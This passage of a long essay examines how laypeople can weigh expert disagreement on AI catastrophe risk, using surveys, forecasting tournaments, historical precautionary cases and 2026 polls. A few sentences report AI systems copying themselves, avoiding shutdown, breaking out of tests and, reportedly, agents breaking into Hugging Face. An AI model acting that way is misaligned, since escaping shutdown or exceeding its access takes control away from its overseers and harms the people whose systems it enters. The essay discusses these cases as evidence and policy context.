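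| 272 AI risk specialists, 2025 | Probability of a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or similar harm within five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from different questions. One person could give the most common answer in all four surveys without contradicting themselves. The results also depend on who is surveyed. On Field's five-point scale, academics rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 3.27 on average, while safety researchers rated it 1.57. In another 2026 survey, IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats, as one might expect from people asked about national security.

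When few researchers answer a survey, the results also depend on which ones do. If 20% of researchers are very worried, and they are twice as likely as the others to respond, they will make up a third of the respondents. If they are half as likely to respond, because they are tired of the subject, they will make up a ninth. Nobody knows which way this bias ran in surveys that 80% to 95% of invited researchers did not answer.

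### Forecasters and their records

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can check later. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Ordinary people can't verify it now, but people in Santa Fe that day will be able to see whether it was right. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice has good reason to trust them on the next one.

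In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting politics and economics. The AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the superforecasters put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

The institute then tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a report by an independent evaluator such as METR that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Learning whether that had happened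 would probably close only about 5% of the gap.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about speed, and their views on speed can now be checked against the record.

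*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published by the writer Benjamin Todd in October 2026, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

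This should make a layperson trust superforecasters less about how quickly AI will advance. It is much weaker evidence about their forecasts of catastrophe, because a forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do but wrong about whether it will do harm. Suppose a sceptic thought there was a 10% chance of very powerful AI this century and a 1% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.1%. If recent progress persuades the sceptic to raise the first figure to 90%, the total rises ninefold to 0.9%, but the sceptic would still disagree strongly with someone who puts it at 20%.

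No record exists for the second figure because nobody has yet built such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that forecasters will never make enough predictions to show who judges very small risks well. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a description of experts' estimates of doom as "just giving you their gut feeling".

### Combining the estimates

A government that can't tell which expert is right might combine their estimates. If three experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 5% and 50%, the average is 18.4% and the median, or middle estimate, is 5%.

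Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the three odds together, take the cube root and convert the result back into a probability. The odds here are about 0.001, 0.053 and 1. Their product is about 0.0000527 and its cube root is about 0.037, which gives a combined probability of 3.6%.

No rule is best for every situation. The average is right if one of the three experts is correct and the government has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has made a rough estimate of the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Either description could fit the expert disagreement about AI.

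The choice matters for policy. In the earlier example, a technology yields 100 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't. A delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth but reveal whether the technology is safe. Never building it is worth 0.

| Rule | Combined risk | Value of building now | Value of waiting and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 18.4% | −102 | 73 |
| Median | 5% | 45 | 86 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 3.6% | 60 | 87 |

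If the only options are to build now or never, the average favours never and the other two rules favour building. A minister could settle the policy by choosing a formula, without learning anything about AI. If waiting would reveal the truth, though, all three rules favour waiting. In this example, waiting is best whenever the combined risk is above about 1%, so the government doesn't need a precise figure.

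One very confident expert can still change the answer. If the most optimistic of the three says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the average barely moves, but the geometric mean falls to 0.4%, and building now becomes the best choice. If any expert said the risk was exactly zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others said. A government that uses the geometric mean should therefore ask for especially good evidence from anyone who gives an extreme figure.

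Saeri and colleagues report averages, and they say that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. An average of 20% could mean that nearly everyone said 20%, or that a fifth of the panel was almost certain of catastrophe and the rest saw hardly any danger. The experts had also read each other's answers, so their final estimates were less independent than 272 separate ones would have been.

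### Who gains from alarm and from reassurance

Goldman gives an example of how interests affect research. Among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, because people can sincerely believe what it suits them to believe.

AI companies may gain from alarm as well as reassurance. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. However, warnings from executives have also led to lawsuits, proposed bans and demands for outside inspection, outcomes that no company would seek from marketing. The best commercial message would presumably be that AI is very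 powerful and the company has it under control.

Among ordinary researchers, those in industry seem less alarmed about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about it. In Field's smaller survey, people in industry agreed most strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers, who would have less work if the danger were imaginary, agreed least. Both groups hold opinions that suit their jobs, although some of them probably chose the job because of the opinion.

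A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it has to sacrifice something to do so. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger. But suppose 6% of employees would resign in protest if the danger was real, and only 1% would if it wasn't. One resignation then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by six, provided the public would have been just as likely to hear about an employee who stayed because they felt reassured. In practice it wouldn't, because journalists don't write stories about researchers who are content to stay.

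Hinton's resignation from Google and Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic are good evidence that both meant what they said, but weaker evidence that they were right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The same applies to a sceptic who loses friends or funding by calling the warnings exaggerated.

Biases that a whole field shares are harder for a layperson to spot, because a second expert from the same field may share them. Goldman notes that a research community may exaggerate its findings to outsiders when it competes for money. People who study extinction risks compete for grants from donors who worry about extinction, and people who build AI depend on investors who expect it to succeed.

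### What a layperson may reasonably conclude

Laypeople have no good way to choose between estimates of 0.12% and 20%. But they can distrust anyone who is nearly certain, because nobody has the theory or the track record to justify near-certainty in either direction. They can also reject the claim that only a few eccentrics worry about catastrophe, since researchers with excellent credentials share that worry and half of Grace's respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more.

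Societies should ask what an expert's estimate of the risk means. In September 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it "without more robust alignment". His warning is conditional, so somebody who expects alignment to improve in time could agree with it and still be optimistic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which quotes him, points out that inside an AI laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety warning like one about an aeroplane. The public's reaction is understandable, since an airline this uncertain about a new aircraft would not be allowed to carry passengers in it.

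Experts also agree more about what people should do than about the probability of disaster. Only 17% of Field's respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Two thirds of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues wanted the people who create AI systems to be held responsible for the systems' effects. The panel of Saeri and colleagues gave developers and governments the main responsibility for nearly every risk. That agreement is enough reason for a voter to support safety research, testing and clear responsibility.

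Supporting a long ban or maximum speed requires much more confidence in one group of experts. Before trusting either side that much, a voter could ask each to name a result that would change its mind. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow, and anyone can compare their predictions with what happens over the next few years.

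## How earlier expert warnings turned out

Forecasts about AI will take years to check, but many older warnings about other technologies can already be checked. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places the fear of AI at the end of a long line of predicted disasters, including nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion, none of which has destroyed civilization so far. This record offers limited reassurance about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a warning that came true. Smaller dangers are more informative, since people survive both false alarms and missed warnings and can count them.

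### Counting the two errors

The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume appeared in 2001. It contains 14 case studies from 1896 to 2000, including asbestos, in which governments failed to act on an early warning. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite error, acting on a warning that proved unfounded, but received no suitable ones. The agency acknowledged that most contributors had taken part in the events they described, so they knew the subject well but were hardly neutral. The volume shows that governments can do great harm by ignoring good evidence for decades, but it can't show how often this happens, because the editors went looking for such cases.

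A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), tried to fill the gap. For it, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, most of them from a handful of books. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected danger did not exist. Their full list divides as follows:

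| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones |
| People raised an alarm but no government regulated | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced. But four in 88 is the share of critics' examples that met a demanding test for false alarms, not the share of all warnings that are false. Counting only the real risks and the false alarms raises the proportion to four in 32, or 12.5%. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms, and assuming they were all mistaken, raises it to 15 in 43, or 35%.

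The test also makes it hard to clear any product. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. A harmless product can stay in the "jury is still out" row forever. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and Tickner called some risks real although nobody had demonstrated harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

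Other reviews of past warnings reached very different results. The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971 and judged 18 valid, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Green (2011), in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished paper written to cast doubt on warnings about climate change, picked 26 environmental alarms and found none accurate. The share of warnings that proved right is 0% in Green's list, 58% in Mazur's and 88% among Hansen and Tickner's 32 settled cases.

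Some of the difference comes from how people judged the same case. The statistician Gelman, who had studied radon in homes, found in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013) that Green's list coded the radon warning as wrong in direction, as if the gas saved lives. The usual view is that radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States, and Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk. Nobody should take any of these percentages as the starting probability for a warning about AI.

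Mazur's more useful finding is that warnings from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution proved right more often than those from officials or campaigners, and that the amount of hype in the press made no difference. By that standard, a careful report on how AI agents broke out of a test deserves more weight than an open letter, even one with thousands of signatures. This is only a rule of thumb, since Rachel Carson wrote her influential warning about pesticides as a journalist.

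### What a false alarm can cost

The most expensive of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials halted the programme after receiving 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was more common among the vaccinated. Six of those patients had died. The flu never came back, and more than 4,100 lawsuits followed.

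President Ford was wrong about the danger of swine flu in 1976, but Hansen and Tickner think his decision to vaccinate the country was defensible given what scientists knew, and they are probably right. The flu of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans. But one adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, and the advisory committee never openly debated the idea. Some officials thought that distributing the vaccine after the virus reappeared would take too long. The programme went ahead even though two studies soon suggested that the virus was mild. With AI, an if-then commitment, which specifies in advance what evidence would trigger an action, could guard against the same mistake.

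### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* describes how air currents carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, where sunlight frees their chlorine, and how the chlorine then destroys ozone in a chain of reactions without being used up, so it can destroy more.

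In the late 1970s, nobody had yet observed CFCs damaging the ozone layer. The United States still banned them as spray-can propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production a year later, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. The American ban was cheap because other propellants already existed. Manufacturers went on using CFCs in refrigerators, foams and electronics, where replacing them was harder.

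In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the models of the time had not predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists announced the results of research flights that firmly tied the loss to chlorine. The treaty at first required governments to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

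The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066 (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026).

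IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) calls the response to ozone depletion a "spectacular" use of precaution. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". Farman's verdict fits the dates better. Although the spray-can ban came before proof of damage, the treaty took 13 years and arrived after a hole had opened in the ozone layer. The experts' warnings had also been too mild, a possibility people tend to forget when they ask whether a warning is exaggerated.

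### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered bacterium, for example one carrying a gene from a tumour virus, could escape from a laboratory and infect people. They had a plausible account of how this might happen but no evidence that it had. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

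The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the experiments under rules they wrote themselves, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* recounts. The rules required stricter precautions for riskier experiments, many of which had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later, as experience showed that the dangers were smaller than many had feared.

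No known epidemic has come from this research. The warning therefore looks like a false alarm, though it led only to some months of delay and several years of extra laboratory precautions. Hansen and Tickner's list leaves it out, which is another reason not to rely on their total. To the people involved, the burden felt greater. The magazine Distillations quotes James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, who called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". By 1977 Berg was complaining to a senator that the politics had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

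A different criticism is that the scientists kept the public out. Shobita Parthasarathy argues in *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) that a meeting of 140 American and British scientists may have made it harder for researchers to consider the rest of the world's concerns. One of the four non-scientists who attended in 1975 says that participants at a reunion 25 years later agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because its organizers confined it to safety (*The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing*, Genetic Literacy Project, 2015).

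That restriction made agreement possible but postponed questions about what people should use the technology for. The public soon demanded a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether Harvard could do the research, and a panel of residents later allowed it with a few extra conditions. AI companies that write their own safety rules can expect similar demands.

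### Genetically modified crops

Scientists later used recombinant DNA to add genes to crops, producing, for example, maize that makes its own insecticide. Critics warned of plausible dangers, including new allergens, harm to other insects and the spread of the genes to wild plants. The European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. European farmers have since grown only one such crop on any significant scale, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain.

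People have eaten genetically modified crops since the mid-1990s, and the main scientific academies that have reviewed the evidence consider the approved ones no riskier to eat than ordinary crops. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless put them in the "jury is still out" category. That seems too cautious for food safety but is easier to defend for ecological effects, since weeds that resist the herbicides used on some modified crops have become a serious nuisance.

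Nobody can say exactly what Europe lost by being cautious about genetically modified crops, because nobody knows which crops companies would have developed for a welcoming market. One visible sign of the loss came in 2012, when the German chemical company BASF decided to move its plant-biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. Europeans themselves gave up little, since they had plenty of ordinary food and kept importing modified soya for animal feed.

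Poorer countries had more to lose from precautions against genetically modified food. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused genetically modified maize sent as aid, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe. Sunstein's point about cheap nutrition applies here, because a precaution may harm others much more than it harms the people who choose it. The same could happen if rich countries delayed AI that would mainly help places with few doctors.

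### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things build their proteins and DNA from only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They thought building one was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the idea.

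Others accept the concern but question the confidence behind it. One immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) wanted a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs doctors could use. Experiments can test parts of the argument, such as how immune cells react to mirror molecules. But no experiment can safely show what a living mirror bacterium would do outdoors, so scientists have to judge the most serious claim without direct observation.

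Scientists have responded quickly, though without binding rules. A statement signed at a 2025 conference at Asilomar opposed creating mirror life unless research "convincingly demonstrates" that it would not pose severe risks, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told The Biologist he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to build such an organism is growing (BBC Science Focus).

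Most of the argument now is about where mirror-life research should stop. Mirror-image proteins last longer in the body and could make good drugs, so few people want to ban them. But each new mirror-image component also brings a complete mirror cell closer. *Mirror Life* (2025) discusses two articles on the dispute, including a September 2025 *Nature* commentary in which the chemist Ting Zhu asked whether research on the molecules themselves should end. People who want to ban superintelligence but keep useful AI also have to decide where to stop, and their problem is harder because AI's intermediate products already earn a great deal of money.

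### When prevention looks like a mistake

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The Savvy Gamer's *20 Tech Fears That Turned Out to Be Overblown* lists the Y2K problem first but credits the repairs and calls it "a rare win for preparation". An overblown fear and successful repairs can't both fully explain why so little went wrong, and the outcome alone can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

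Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was serious, and a 90% chance that the repairs would prevent serious trouble if it was. A quiet New Year should lower their estimate of serious danger only to 47%, because they expected quiet either way. If nobody had made any repairs, and a serious danger had a 90% chance of causing visible trouble, the same quiet New Year would lower the estimate to 9%.

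Italy and Russia spent relatively little on preparing for Y2K and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money spent elsewhere was wasted. But they also depended less on computers and used software that companies abroad had already fixed. Officials who prevent an AI disaster will probably face the same doubts about whether their precautions were needed. They would have a better answer if they recorded beforehand what they expected to happen without them.

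### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once and larger ones over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the intervals allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the approach was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

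In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it was concerned about misuse. Six months later, it had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies. It also had some evidence that the concern was reasonable, because in one test 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and hoped to give future developers a test case.

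The fear over GPT-2 was about the kind of technology more than the model itself, which is weak by today's standards. Better models did later write convincing spam, though people often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Delaying GPT-2's release did almost no harm, but it also prevented little, because others could copy the work within months.

Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, still supports its proposal that governments monitor AI. But he has become more wary of giving them power, because "policy is a ratchet" (Willison, 2024). The episode may also have made later warnings less credible. In *GPT-2* (AbuAssar, 2026), an online forum discussion, one commenter thought the caution in 2019 was more reasonable than the alarm over Claude Mythos, which they called a marketing gimmick. This is one person's opinion, but Mythos is the model that led Amodei to ask for binding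 rules.

### How advanced AI compares

The cases differ in ways that affected how easily people could respond:

| Case | Could people undo the harm? | Substitutes | Who had to cooperate | Money at stake | Could anyone measure the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, over decades | Cheap for sprays, slower for other uses | A limited number of producers, then all governments | Considerable | Yes |
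| Recombinant DNA | Perhaps not after an escape | Weakened bacteria | A small community of laboratories | Little at first | Largely |
| Modified crops | Partly, since genes can spread | Ordinary crops | A few seed companies and many farmers | Large | Partly |
| Mirror life | Probably not | Mirror molecules without living cells | A few laboratories so far | Little so far | Only in parts |
| Y2K | Mostly | Repaired software | Every owner, each for their own system | Large, but owners gained from repairs | Yes, by changing a clock |
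| GPT-2 | Not after publication | Smaller versions | One company and its imitators | Little | Partly |
| Advanced AI | Perhaps not | Narrower AI, for some uses | A few leading companies in rival countries | Enormous | Only for existing systems |

Mirror life is the closest case to advanced AI on reversibility and measurement, but the two differ in how much money is at stake. Biologists could give up mirror cells without closing a profitable business, and Berg's colleagues stopped their experiments two years before the founding of Genentech, the first big company to exploit the technique. The leading AI companies would have to restrain products that already bring in over $100 billion a year. In that respect AI is closer to leaded petrol and the other missed warnings in the second *Late lessons* volume, in which the European Environment Agency found that the businesses responsible acted slowly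 and sometimes obstructively.

Substitutes can change those incentives. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but began supporting international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell replacements. Narrow AI could substitute for advanced AI in medicine, but it would be a poor option for a firm that wants to automate most office work.

The ozone dispute also ended largely because scientists measured chlorine and ozone loss in the same air and found that the two matched. AI researchers can measure how often today's models deceive or disobey, but they have no agreed way to predict a superintelligence's behaviour from those measurements. Without one, AI experts will probably disagree for longer than atmospheric chemists did.

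These six or seven hand-picked cases can't show that the warnings about AI are true, and they are an even worse basis for estimating a probability than Hansen and Tickner's 88. They do count against two popular generalizations, that alarmed experts are always wrong and that precaution is always worthwhile. They also lend some support to acting early when doing so has few drawbacks. Few people now regret the ban on CFC sprays, and the pause in DNA research did little lasting damage even though the danger proved small.

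How a government withdraws a precaution also matters. Clark's ratchet fairly describes Europe's policy on modified crops, which has changed much less than the evidence about food safety. The DNA rules did loosen, partly because the scientists at Asilomar had treated them as provisional from the start. A legislature that restricts AI could also make its rules provisional by setting a review date and stating what evidence would lead it to relax them.

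## What the public thinks and what it is entitled to decide

Legislators who restrict AI, or later relax the restrictions, have to answer to voters. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI many times in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Amodei called for a slowdown. Most people were worried and wanted stricter rules, but few considered AI the most important issue in the November elections.

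### The American polls of autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% said yes and 9% said no. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The university questioned 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

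The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

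CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reports another poll that also found Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it told them meant AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that a smaller majority, 58%, opposed companies building it, and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it.

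Americans worry more about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33% in the Quinnipiac poll. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. But many of the people who want the government to step in don't expect it to do well, since 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI.

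### Experts and other countries

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found most of the experts through conference programmes. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet in both groups, a little under 60% feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

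Answers to another of Pew's questions suggest that the gap reflects what each group expects to gain from AI, rather than ignorance. About three quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with only about a quarter of the public. Both groups may be right, since people who build AI for a living can expect to gain more from it than people who drive lorries.

Opinion varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned, compared with only 16% of South Koreans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, though Ipsos reaches mainly urban, educated people in China. People who are less afraid of AI can still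 want rules for it. In a British survey of about 3,500 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

### How far to trust the figures

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on what other options people are given. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked Americans about an immediate pause. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes a poll in which Axios and Harris asked people to choose between caution and speed.

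| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Which of four options for the pace of development comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two thirds do |
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Should companies get AI right even if progress is slower, or rush and risk mistakes? | 77% get it right, 23% move fast |

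Support for a stop was about half as high in the poll that also offered a slowdown. The two surveys were a year apart, but Americans had more reason to worry in 2026, so the gap in time probably doesn't explain the difference. The institute's survey also found nearly three quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third of its respondents supported both that and a pause. It seems likelier that many of them were agreeing with anything that sounded careful than that they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. The Axios and Harris question hardly offered a choice, since almost nobody wants to risk mistakes.

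The order of questions can also matter, as Fox News warns in the notes to its polls. The campaign group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could become dangerous, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons". The next question listed was whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe. People who have just read about nuclear weapons are more likely to say yes.

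People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one sample agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a similar sample agreed with the reverse. Pollsters can reduce this bias by making people choose between two positions. The think tank AIPI did this in June for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which polled 1,007 likely voters and paired most options with the strongest objection to them.

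The 86% support for safety standards is more reliable than most of these figures because the question mentioned a drawback, slower AI development. Gallup found 80% support with similar wording a year earlier (Public Citizen, *AI Polling Memo*, 2026). But people who already think AI is moving too fast won't see a slowdown as a drawback. A harder test would be to ask whether they would accept the same standards if that meant getting a cancer treatment two years later or letting a Chinese company take the lead.

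### Whether AI moved votes

People can sincerely hold an opinion without voting on it. In mid-October, another AP-NORC poll found that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

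Other evidence seems to contradict this. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* cites polling in which AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) draws on exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor.

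Most of this conflict again comes from differences in the questions. A voter allowed to name only one issue will often choose the cost of living, but may still call data centres a major factor when a pollster asks about them. The CBS exit polls also show that the issue had little effect on some people's votes. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

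The clearest votes were local. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 ballot contests on November 3, though such measures presumably reach the ballot mostly where opposition is already strong. Voters there worried about electricity bills and water as well as AI, so one can't read the results as a judgement on superintelligence.

A politician who supports safety standards therefore has little to fear from voters but can't expect much reward from them. Organized groups have more influence when voters care about an issue only mildly. Leading the Future, a political network that supports AI development, announced about $100 million in backing when it started in 2025. Mills reports, however, that Buchanan's respondents named AI companies, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

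### What citizens say after hearing evidence

People answering a poll spend a few seconds on each question. A mini-public gives a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, enough time to hear evidence, question experts and deliberate before making recommendations.

In 2019, two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester each spent five days considering whether they would accept a less accurate AI system if it could explain its decisions. The organizers chose each jury's 18 members to resemble the wider population. The jurors heard from expert witnesses and considered four uses of AI. For diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Someone having a stroke needs the right diagnosis and can't do much with an explanation, while a rejected job applicant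 can use one to challenge the decision. Britain's data-protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on their findings in the guidance it published the following year.

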